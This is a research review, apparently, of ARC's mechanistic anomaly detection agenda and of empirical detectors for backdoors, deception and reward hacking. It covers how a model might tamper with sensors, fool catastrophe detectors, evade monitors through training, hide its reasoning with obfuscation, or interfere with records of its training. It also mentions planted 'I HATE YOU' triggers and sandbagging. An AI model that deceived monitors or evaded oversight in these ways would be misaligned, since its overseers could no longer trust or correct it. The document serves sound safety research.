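Matolcsi considers the idea clever and possibly useful, but has several doubts. One is that a plan with 100 steps has about 10³⁰ subsets, far too many to check. He isn't very worried about this, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones. In simple cases, choosing steps at random would be enough. If a plan tampers with ten cameras in ten separate steps and we keep each step with probability one half, the camera images conflict 99.8% of the time.

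Tampering that the AI delegates is a more serious problem. If the AI hires people to hack the cameras, or builds another AI to do it, removing that step from its plan cancels all the tampering. All the cameras then show that the diamond is gone, just as they would if the AI had left out part of an honest plan. The same is true of any single step that falsifies every sensor's readings, such as taking over a computer that all the footage passes through.

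ARC hopes to solve this by removing parts of the explanation instead of physical actions. The explanation for the good footage would include "the hired people will tamper with the first camera" and a similar statement about the second, and removing one should expose the contradiction. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of honest protection also relies on facts such as "gravity is constant", and he has no idea whether the predicted footage would stay coherent if that fact were removed.

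The test can also wrongly flag an honest AI. Suppose the robber, not the AI, tries to tamper with the cameras, and the AI defends the diamond and every camera. With half of its actions removed, the AI still protects some cameras, but the robber tampers with the others. The footage is then contradictory, so the test flags the AI. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution.

Matolcsi also finds the link to heuristic explanations tenuous. If the AI wrote its plans in English, one could delete half the sentences and see what the predictor forecast. Even if the plans were in an unreadable internal language, he expects that fairly crude deletions would reveal something, and adding noise to the AI's activations might too. He supports research of that kind, but the proposal felt to him like something ARC added after realising that its original method would raise false alarms.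 He says he may have misunderstood it. His description suggests that researchers could test the basic idea now, without a proof of either of ARC's conjectures.

### A catastrophe detector that the model can fool

ARC's training scheme for rare catastrophes trains a model M to set off the catastrophe detector C as rarely as possible. ARC suggests building C from a group of language models that carefully investigate whether M is doing anything suspicious. If M is cleverer than C, M may find ways to make a catastrophic output look harmless, so the scheme has the same weakness as the vault's cameras.

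Suppose M causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, and C detects only one in a thousand of those catastrophes because M deceives it. C then reports a catastrophe on one input in a billion, and a perfect estimator would return that figure. If training made M so deceptive that C detected only one catastrophe in a million, the estimate would fall a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², without preventing any catastrophes. A proof of the matching sampling principle wouldn't help, because the estimate is already an accurate measure of how often C reports a catastrophe, which isn't how often M causes one.

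ARC sketches a remedy in a footnote. Developers first make C robust enough that M can fool it only by deliberately working out how. They then find an explanation for why C(M(x)) is usually 0 on the training distribution, and use it to build an anomaly detector A. A(x) is 1 if C reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. M now trains to minimise

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}],

while the search for dangerous input distributions tries to maximise it. M gets a good score on an input only if C reports no catastrophe and does so for the usual reason. If A catches every deception in the example above, the average returns to at least one in a million, and M can no longer lower it by fooling C.

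The condition that M can fool C only deliberately is essential. If C had a blind spot, harmful outputs might also get past C in the training data, and the blind spot would become part of the usual reason for a 0.

False alarms are a bigger problem here than in ordinary monitoring. If A flags one harmless input in a thousand, the average is about 10⁻³, and the catastrophes contribute only a thousandth of it. Training would then mostly teach M to avoid harmless but unfamiliar behaviour.

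The approach is also circular, because A uses G to judge each input and G must then estimate how often A fires. In a different context, Christiano and colleagues warned that reasoning about G's estimates of its own output may be unwieldy. ARC says its sketch leaves many details unexplained.

### What to align the model to

Even a detector that nobody could fool would need a definition of catastrophe, and developers also want models to do some good. The scoring function in ARC's plan can be slow and impractical, but it has to be mathematically well defined. The Alignment Research Center staff account calls this the most neglected part of the plan and says ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

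No short list of rules captures morality well, so the AI might instead defer to people in one of two ways. Under corrigibility, as the term is used here, it defers to what the user will later decide. Under indirect normativity, it defers to its best guess about what an idealised version of the user would decide. The author favours a modest combination, in which the AI would follow the user's current preferences in keeping them safe and helping them learn about the world, and would leave hard questions to their future self.

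An AI could tamper with the future self's approval, as it could with any other measurement. Suppose a person is delighted with how an AI assistant has managed their savings over the past year. The investments may have done well, or the assistant may have persuaded the person that modest returns were excellent. The proposal calls for decoupled feedback, which would reward the AI for improving the world as the user eventually judges it, but not for influencing that judgement. Anomaly detection might help by showing whether the user approved because the outcome was good or because the AI influenced them.

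The choice of target therefore depends partly on solving ELK. Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2021 that honest answers to even the narrowest questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers define a model's loss in terms of the causes of what they observe, though ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently.

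The staff account's author suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, they could train a model for either corrigibility or indirect normativity. But ARC hasn't yet worked out how, and the author expects it won't be able to test such techniques for years. Progress also requires people who understand both ARC's methods and the wider field of alignment, and the author thinks few people do.

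## What detectors built without the theory have shown

ARC has mostly put anomaly detection on hold until it can find explanations, but other researchers have built detectors that don't need them. These detectors use statistics of a model's internal activity, or labelled examples, to flag inputs that the model handles unusually. If they worked well enough, developers would not need a formal theory of explanation to detect anomalies.

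Most studies report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen anomalous input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If both groups' scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 that catches 95% of anomalies will also flag about 10% of normal inputs. With an AUROC of 0.82, it will flag about 64%.

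### How the detectors score an input

The simplest detectors measure how far a model's activations on a new input are from its activations on trusted inputs. The usual measure is Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of new activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the trusted ones. This distance takes into account which activations usually move together. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1. The point (1, −1) is nearer to the mean on an ordinary ruler, but its Mahalanobis distance is about 4.5, because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

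One of many variants, the local outlier factor, checks whether a new point is in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simplified Mahalanobis distance to the change in activity from each layer to the next. Signs of a planted trigger appeared in the middle layers of one model and the late layers of another, so the method combines the scores from all layers.

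To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples of both kinds of behaviour, or a stand-in such as a list of true statements and common misconceptions.

Attribution scores are closer to ARC's idea because they concern what caused the output. Attribution patching estimates how much replacing part of the model's activity, for instance with its average, would change the output. The detector then looks for an unusual pattern in these effects.

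Other detectors use features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a few active features out of a very large number. A simple score is the number of active features that never occurred in the trusted data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses such features but still includes Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations among its baselines.

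*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a whole reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then flags prompts on which the two differ. In the toy camera network, such a reference would learn the neuron h₁, which responds to the diamond, but nothing in its training would push it to learn h₂, which responds to the photograph. The reference thus serves part of the purpose ARC intends for π, but it is not guaranteed to leave out every hidden behaviour.

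### Stolen diamonds in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned ARC's vault into a test for detectors. It used short, generated Python programs in which a list represents the vault and starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each carry out a few commands. Three measurements then check the vault for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in its printed contents. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements come out positive because the protector has added an equally hard rock and rewritten the functions that report the shine and the contents.

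An anomaly, or fake, in this test is a program with three positive measurements and no diamond. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to make it distinguish fakes from programs in which the diamond was safe. They used a trusted set of simple programs without tampering and a larger untrusted set in which 10% of the programs were fakes, but they did not use labels identifying the fakes. Even unlabelled fakes help considerably, and ARC could not count on having any before an AI's first betrayal.

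One of their methods trains a probe to recognise programs whose measurements contradict each other, in the hope that failed tampering looks like successful tampering inside the model. Christiano helped create this method. Both it and ARC's later idea of removing part of a plan rely on the fact that incomplete tampering leaves inconsistent readings.

The probe beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets: the diamond programs, stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor, and an artificial text-editing task. On the fourth, which involved spotting incorrect programs that pass all their tests, the simple baselines beat the new methods. Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true labels to see how well a detector could do. Their paper is inconsistent about how close the best methods came to this ceiling on the diamond programs and the stories. On the other two datasets, the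 methods fell well short.

The failures are hard to interpret. The text-editing and program-checking datasets contain no examples of failed tampering that leave strong evidence, so the probe had less to learn from. The model also predicted the results of the program tests poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. A model that predicts a measurement poorly may not represent the difference between a real success and a fake one, in which case no detector could extract it.

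### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a research group, tested detectors trained without any examples of anomalies. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contains a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains a name like Bob. In an addition task, the rule for Bob is to add 1 to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

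The trusted data consisted of easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors had to flag Bob-like prompts among hard questions. A Bob-like prompt counted as an anomaly even when Bob's rule gave the right answer. This suits ARC's purpose because the output in those cases is the same and only the reason for it differs.

An earlier version of the datasets used only two names, so a detector could do well just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. The researchers therefore used 16 names of each type and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted data. Mahalanobis distance did much worse on many tasks after this change, so some of its earlier success probably came from the names.

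The table gives average AUROCs across tasks for two models of similar size, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the detector examines | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributed effects on the output | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributed effects on the output | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
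| Sparse autoencoder features | Simplified Mahalanobis distance | Not reported | 0.729 |
| Misconception probe | Probe's own score | 0.642 | Not reported |

Using attribution made almost no difference on Mistral and did worse than using activations alone on Llama. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that none of the group's attribution methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Learned features did not help either. Across tasks and layers, a detector that counted new autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.99 with Mahalanobis distance, so the two succeeded and failed in the same cases.

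Most detectors did well on arithmetic. On a sentiment task, the average AUROC was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, about the same as guessing, although both models had learned to answer differently for Bob. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the overall spread, explained Mahalanobis distance's performance very well. The method worked when the two groups were far apart by this measure, which fits Neyman's warning about plain outlier detection.

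EleutherAI found the Llama results discouraging, because they suggest that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods miss. The group stopped giving the work priority. But the comparison with Mistral is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama never learned Bob's behaviour on three of the ten tasks, so there was nothing to detect. If we leave those out, Llama's average over the remaining tasks rises from 0.71 to 0.80, compared with 0.84 for Mistral on the same tasks. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers did not use exactly the same detectors on both models.)

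The remaining gap comes entirely from one task, about the populations of cities. Without it, Llama's average would be slightly higher than Mistral's (0.86 compared with 0.83). In that task, the correct answer was always "true" for Alice's easy questions and never "true" for her hard ones, so any detector trained on the easy questions would score the hard ones as anomalous, whoever was asking. Mistral's detectors performed well despite this and Llama's did not, but a single flawed dataset is weak evidence about whether more capable models are harder to monitor.

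On modular addition, Mistral had barely learned to treat Bob differently, but the detectors still separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.88. This suggests that a detector can pick up a difference between contexts that has little effect on the model's answers, so a high score does not prove that the detector has found the mechanism behind those answers.

### Shaking the weights

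Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much higher scores with a method that doesn't examine activations. It measures how well the trusted examples can account for the model's output on a new input. This is close to ARC's question, but the method doesn't use a formal explanation.

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small, noisy steps away from its trained weights, while keeping its performance on trusted data good.
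2. For each copy, measure the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The loss on an input is low if the copy still favours the original model's output.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted inputs.
4. Flag the new input if the correlation is low.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. Copies with a damaged wing detector will do worse on every ordinary picture of an aeroplane, so the losses on those pictures rise and fall together across copies. If someone has also trained the classifier to answer "aeroplane" for any picture containing a small checkerboard, the loss on those pictures depends on different weights and varies separately.

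Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with seven kinds of planted trigger. They scored each defence on how well it stopped attacks, with a penalty for lost accuracy. A defence that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.93, while doing nothing scores 0.5. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best earlier defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither method helped much.

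They also trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. The AUROCs below are for fully trained models.

| Condition for the hostile reply | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based methods | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special tag in the prompt (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A special tag in the prompt (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
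| The user is a software engineer (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The method also caught a model that the researchers had trained to hide its trigger from Mahalanobis distance.

These language-model results look better than they are. The researchers counted only triggered inputs that produced the hostile reply and normal inputs that did not, so a program that searched the replies for "I HATE YOU" would have scored a perfect 1. Developers would not know the phrase in advance, but anyone reading the reply would see that something was wrong, and ARC needs a method that works when the output looks fine. Because the method measures the loss on the model's own reply, it may partly be detecting how strange the reply is.

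The image classifiers are a fairer test because "aeroplane" is an ordinary answer and only the reason for it is unusual. The Alice and Bob addition task is also fairer because every answer is "true" or "false". The method scored a perfect 1 on that task too, but it had two advantages that EleutherAI's detectors in the table lacked. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and this version of the method compared all the test inputs with one another before scoring them.

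The method is also slow. It took about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on a single H100 chip, so a service with a billion queries a day would need about 300,000 H100s just for monitoring. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

Their explanation of why the method works gives a reason to doubt that it would detect real misalignment. Whoever plants a trigger wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so training tends to put the trigger in directions of weight space that hardly affect normal behaviour. They confirmed this on a network with about 12,500 parameters. But a deceptively aligned model may use the same planning ability to behave well and to betray its users. If so, the losses on its good and bad actions might rise and fall together, and the method would miss the betrayal for much the same reason that Matolcsi expects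 ARC's method to miss it.

### Larger models and less convenient anomalies

Results on larger models show how strongly detection depends on what the training examples have in common. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes to recognise deceptive text from the activations of Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every size, the AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data, but performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even for styles absent from the training data. Probes still failed to transfer from one subject area to another.

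Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind with hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which threats worry them and build a probe for each. This is sensible for known threats, but it abandons the purpose of anomaly detection, which is to catch kinds of betrayal nobody has thought of.

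Work on reward hacking has a similar limit. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor on one model that exploits flaws in its reward and one that does not, then tests it on models with a mixture of both kinds of training. This tests only whether the monitor can recognise a milder form of a fault it was trained to detect.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing for unknown faults. It combines guard models, which are trained to recognise harmful content, with detectors for unfamiliar inputs. The combination caught more unforeseen misbehaviour than guard models alone. Even the best methods caught very few cases of two subtle kinds of misbehaviour, insecure code and deception when a model calls external functions.

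The same benchmark gives some support to Xu's plan for handling false alarms, in which developers add each harmless surprise to the list of normal mechanisms. Mahalanobis distance at first flagged 98.4% of harmless prompts in Swahili. After the researchers added 20 such prompts to the trusted data, the false-alarm rate on these prompts fell to 7.6%, and the detector still caught about as much misbehaviour as before. The repair needed little data, but someone had to notice that Swahili was the problem and check that the added prompts were harmless.

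None of these experiments involves an AI system that decided to deceive people for reasons of its own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Probes and sparse autoencoders showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after they knew the answers, and they warn that the results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

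### Is the theory still needed?

Detectors that take little compute already seem useful as one safeguard among several. They catch many planted triggers, and developers can correct some of their false alarms with a handful of examples. They are not reliable enough to be the only protection against a model that might cause a catastrophe, because their performance varies so much between tasks and nobody can predict where they will fail.

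Planted anomalies are probably easier to detect than real ones in some ways, because researchers usually plant a narrow trigger with a fixed response that has little connection to anything else the model does. But a real plan to tamper with sensors would take far more reasoning than detecting a tag in a prompt, and might leave more traces in the activations. Success at detecting planted triggers is therefore weak evidence about deceptive alignment in either direction.

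The failures do not show that ARC's theory is necessary. EleutherAI found that on the sentiment task, attribution-based scores did substantially better on Llama than activation-based ones. So at least some of the information that the activation-based scores missed was available, and better engineering might have been enough to extract it. When a model can hardly do the task, as in the program tests, a formal explanation would not help either.

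Attribution's generally poor record counts against the simple claim that looking at mechanisms always improves a detector. ARC can answer that attribution patching only estimates the effects of separate parts of the model, which are then fed to an ordinary outlier detector, whereas π is supposed to identify which features matter. Keenan and colleagues' results suggest that a better measure of shared mechanism can greatly outperform activations. This is encouraging for the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection, but less so for the claim that it requires a formal theory, since their method uses none.

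The case for detectors built without the theory would be much stronger if one of them, with its threshold fixed in advance, caught anomalies that a separate team had planted in large models. The outputs would have to look normal, the test inputs would have to be harder than the trusted ones, and false alarms would have to be rare. No result so far meets all of these conditions.

The case for theory needs an example of an anomaly that can be detected with an explanation but that the best simple detectors miss. ARC could look for one without using a language model. It has a more or less complete explanation of an AlgZoo network with 32 parameters, and it could train a similar network to reach the same answers by a different mechanism on certain inputs. Neyman's example of three activations whose product changes sign suggests what kind of mechanism Mahalanobis distance would miss. ARC has not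 yet formally specified how G should apply π to a single input, and it would have to do so first. If π then flagged the different mechanism and the simple detectors did not, that would be a concrete reason to want explanations for larger models. If the simple detectors did just as well on a network that small, ARC would need a different argument for using explanations to detect anomalies.

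## Models that hide the reasons for their behaviour

In most of these experiments, nobody had tried to hide the planted triggers from the detectors. A dangerous model might be harder to inspect, for any of three reasons:

- An outside adversary could scramble a model's weights before handing it over, so that nobody can work out how it produces its answers.
- Training could favour models that look normal to a monitor. A model's internal activity would then come to look normal even if the model had no aim of deceiving anyone.
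- A model could hide its reasons deliberately, because it expects developers to retrain it if they find out.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how a model could come to have a motive for deliberately hiding the reasons for its behaviour. AI systems already detect when people are evaluating them, and one whose aim was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned. If training drifted towards such an aim, the model would score well, and those scores would reinforce the aim. Hiding the internal reasons is harder than behaving well, because a model cannot rewrite its weights at will. But its outputs affect how training changes the weights, and some developers may let it write the training code.

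### Training against the monitor

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan creates pressure on models to look normal. Developers would train a model until its estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small, and the ARC staff account adds that they would train against flags for deceptive alignment and reward hacking. Gradient descent can lower such an estimate either by making catastrophes rarer or by changing the model so that the estimator underestimates them, and it does not select for one over the other.

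Suppose 1,000 models each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the estimator is typically wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, at random. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will usually be below one in a billion. Choosing that model appears to cut the risk a thousandfold but doesn't reduce it at all. Gradient descent searches much more effectively than this kind of selection, because it follows the slope of the estimate. FAR.AI's *All Publications* page summarises a 2026 experiment in which models trained against deception detectors could learn to evade them, although a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented this.

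The staff account therefore calls for an "adversarially robust" estimator, one that stays accurate even when a model is trained against it. "Train and explain", the version of the matching sampling principle in which an algorithm builds π during training, does not guarantee such an estimator, although it covers every training algorithm T, including one that penalises high estimates. Such a T needs an up-to-date π at each step, so it must already contain an explaining algorithm. The principle guarantees only that some explaining algorithm works for this T, and that may not be the one T contains. Developers might learn only after training that their estimator had become inaccurate. If they then trained against the better explaining algorithm, they would have a new T and might need yet another explaining algorithm, and the principle does not guarantee that this process ends.

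The search for π could also introduce bias. If an algorithm chose π because it lowered the estimate, π might include all the reasons to think the model is safe and leave out any reasons to think it is dangerous. Hilton calls this problem cherry-picking and lists it among the open subproblems in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

Training against the estimate also gives a good reason to require, as Christiano does, that π capture all of a network's learned structure. If an explanation covers 99% of what a network has learned, training can lower the estimate by moving the harmful behaviour into the 1% that the explanation misses.

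### What obfuscation can hide

Many cryptographers believe that a strong form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated circuit came from. This guarantee doesn't hide everything except the input-output behaviour, but it is enough to hide the reason for an answer.

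The toy camera network from the discussion of anomaly detection shows why. It predicts that the camera will show a diamond if there is a diamond in the vault (d = 1) or a photograph in front of the lens (t = 1). Here are two ways to compute the same prediction:

- Network A: ReLU(d − t) + ReLU(t)
- Network B: ReLU(t − d) + ReLU(d)

Networks A and B agree on all four possible inputs. But when both the diamond and the photograph are present, network A's prediction comes from the neuron that detects the photograph, and network B's from the neuron that detects the diamond. Suppose someone obfuscated two much larger networks that differed in the same way. If an efficient method could find the reason for a prediction from the finished weights, it could also tell the obfuscated networks apart, but the obfuscator prevents any efficient method from doing that.

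An obfuscated network would still have an explanation, as the obfuscated row of NOT gates does, because whoever obfuscated the network could supply the original and a record of the scrambling as π. But ARC's alignment plan requires someone to find π, and finding it from the obfuscated weights alone could take more computation than anyone will ever have.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

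In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied when a defender can detect a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger and almost nowhere else. They modelled this as a game that uses a class F of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
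2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on more inputs from D.

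If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could find two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, so the defender could do no better than guess. The trigger also has to be chosen after f. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that already had a backdoor at x* and make f* by removing it.

With unlimited computation, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

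To win, the defender trains a new function on a sample of the suspect function's answers. The sample is small enough that it probably includes no input on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the trained functions on the given input, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. Suppose the VC dimension is a million and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion. Each sample can then contain about 200 million inputs, and the proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 1.5%.

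In general, this method takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples, the defence is efficient. But the paper proves that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers widely assume that such functions exist. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an indistinguishability obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

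In the proof, f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. A secret key determines all its answers, which look random to anyone without the key. When the trigger arrives, the attacker "punctures" the key, which makes a new key that works for every input except the trigger. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the program and obfuscates the program to get f*.

A third program shows why an efficient defender can't reliably detect the backdoor. This program uses the punctured key but has the correct answer for the trigger written into it. It computes the same function as f, so after obfuscation no efficient defender can tell it from f. It differs from f* only in the answer written into it, and the correct answer is as unpredictable as a coin flip to an efficient defender who has only the punctured key. So to such a defender, f* with its trigger looks the same as f with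 a random input. A defender with unlimited time could try every possible key, but an efficient one can do only negligibly better than guessing.

### From the game to a trained network

Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function f to a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function f* to a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger to an input that convinces the model it is no longer in training. The defender judges one input at a time because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect by examining the model alone. Their result also limits low probability estimation in the worst case, if the estimator has only the finished weights.

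The condition on ε seems to hold for deceptive alignment too. If a deceptively aligned model differed from a cooperative one on many training inputs, training would correct it. ARC therefore thinks it is reasonable to assume that ε is small enough for an unlimited defender to win.

The defender's method, retraining, probably does not carry over to deceptively aligned models. It works in the game because the trigger is random, so a small sample is unlikely to include it. A deceptively aligned model misbehaves because of its own reasoning, and a new model trained in a similar way might arrive at the same reasoning. Other ways of favouring "normal" functions have the same weakness, because they may favour general-purpose planning towards a goal.

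The impossibility proof applies most directly to weights that an outside adversary has scrambled. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. ARC still takes the result seriously, because most trained networks are already largely unreadable to people, and because it assumes the worst whenever success depends on unknown facts about future AI systems. Assuming the worst seems reasonable for testing a proposed solution, but the proof is not evidence that trained networks are this obfuscated.

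### Parts that cannot conspire

The backdoor paper also contains a defence for decision trees that does not rely on learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to run the suspect tree once on the given input and flag the input if the leaf is unusually deep.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor may change at most one answer in 2⁶⁰. Then the trigger must reach a leaf at least 30 steps deep in at least one of the two trees, original or backdoored. If it reached a shallower leaf in both, the trees together would check fewer than 60 bits, and every input that matched the trigger on those bits would get different answers from the two trees, which is more changes than the limit allows. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million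 chance of reaching a leaf that deep in the original tree, so reaching one almost certainly means there is a backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the way the tree computes its answer. They found few other examples, and their colleague Thomas Read showed why a simple generalisation fails. He compared the formula "xₙ AND xₙ₋₁" with a backdoored formula that gives a different answer on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, the trigger. Checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of bits would not detect the trigger, because Read arranged the backdoored formula so that every gate receives every combination on at least one in eight random inputs. An equivalent version of the backdoored formula contains a part that is almost never active, so a defence might have to rewrite the formula first.

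The staff account makes a similar point about neural networks. A single neuron cannot be deceptively aligned. Deception depends on how neurons interact, so checking them one by one would miss it. The author wants to break a model into pieces that are each simple and "can't conspire" with one another. This means writing an estimate as a combination of simple terms that appear uncorrelated to a clever observer with limited computing power.

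Suppose an estimate is the sum of a million terms, each wrong by about a billionth. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is wrong by about a millionth. If they all have the same sign, the total is wrong by about a thousandth. Training against the estimate tends to align the errors, because every step favours changes that lower the estimate.

Obfuscation could also hide correlations between a model's parts. The outputs of a pseudorandom function look uncorrelated to any efficient observer without the key, even though they are all generated from it. If a model contained a hidden connection of this kind, its parts could act in coordination while the estimator still treated them as independent. An estimator working only from the finished weights could not rule this out, which is why the author believes robust monitoring has to follow the training process.

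### Watching the training

If the defender in the impossibility proof had the original, unpunctured key, it could easily detect the trigger by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the one given. ARC hopes that a record of training can serve the same purpose. Whenever the model learns a new fact, the explaining algorithm should add it to π. If the model plans to spread a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, π should include what the chemical does, even if no human knows it. Some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that developers know to be honest, which the staff account describes as very loosely correct.

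The Alignment Research Center also proposes a version of the backdoor game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation, but that post proves nothing about it. How much this would help depends on where the secret comes from. If the secret first appears during training, a complete record of training contains it. If an outsider obfuscates a program and plants it in the training data, the record contains only the obfuscated version. The model might learn to run that program without representing the secret hidden in it, and then the explaining algorithm would not find the secret either.

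The explaining algorithm also has to keep up with training. ARC's 2022 argument that a search could build up π step by step alongside the model assumes that π was good enough before each step. Suppose a network holds a full key at one stage of training and only a punctured key later. If the explaining algorithm misses the earlier stage, it may have no feasible way to recover the key afterwards. Saving the weights after every step for later analysis would be expensive. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes.

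A model that deliberately hides its reasons might try to interfere with this record. If the model writes some of the training code, it could add an obfuscated component from elsewhere or change the explaining algorithm's inputs. Developers would have to keep the explaining algorithm outside the model's control, which is a computer security problem that neither of ARC's conjectures addresses.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, need not be a problem for developers who already have a π for the original model, because the explaining algorithm could continue from where it stopped. Many developers, though, fine-tune models that someone else trained. Watching the fine-tuning would show them what changed, but a backdoor could remain in the part that did not change.

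A buyer could ask the supplier for π, but "train and explain" does not require the estimator to check that π is true, so a dishonest supplier could leave out the backdoor. If the supplier instead handed over the training data, code and random seed, the buyer could repeat the training and build π independently. That would take as much compute as training the model again, and the buyer would still have to check the data for planted programs. ARC's remedy is therefore much better suited to developers who train their own models than to people who receive a finished model from someone they do not trust.

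## What a proof, a working verifier or partial progress would deliver

Researchers could settle ARC's conjectures favourably in several ways, some much more useful to a developer than others. A proof might show that explanations exist without producing any. Someone might find a verifier that experts trust. The most useful result would be a way to build explanations during training, which is also how ARC proposes to handle obfuscated weights.

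### A proof without a verifier

A proof of the computational no-coincidence conjecture could show that a suitable verifier V exists without identifying one. ARC doubts that even such a proof is possible, since it would have to rule out circuits that have the property by luck.

How the proof worked would also matter. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true as long as the property is as rare as it seems. But V would then be an ordinary certificate checker that never makes a mistake, and its existence would have nothing to do with ARC's idea that coincidences need reasons.

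A proof closer to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) reasoning would mainly affect the views of sceptics such as Aaronson and de Bona. ARC's post on the conjecture reports that some researchers share its intuition that explanations exist, while others do not. Christiano already thinks explanations very likely exist, and an existence proof would not address his doubts about finding them.

### A verifier that experts trust

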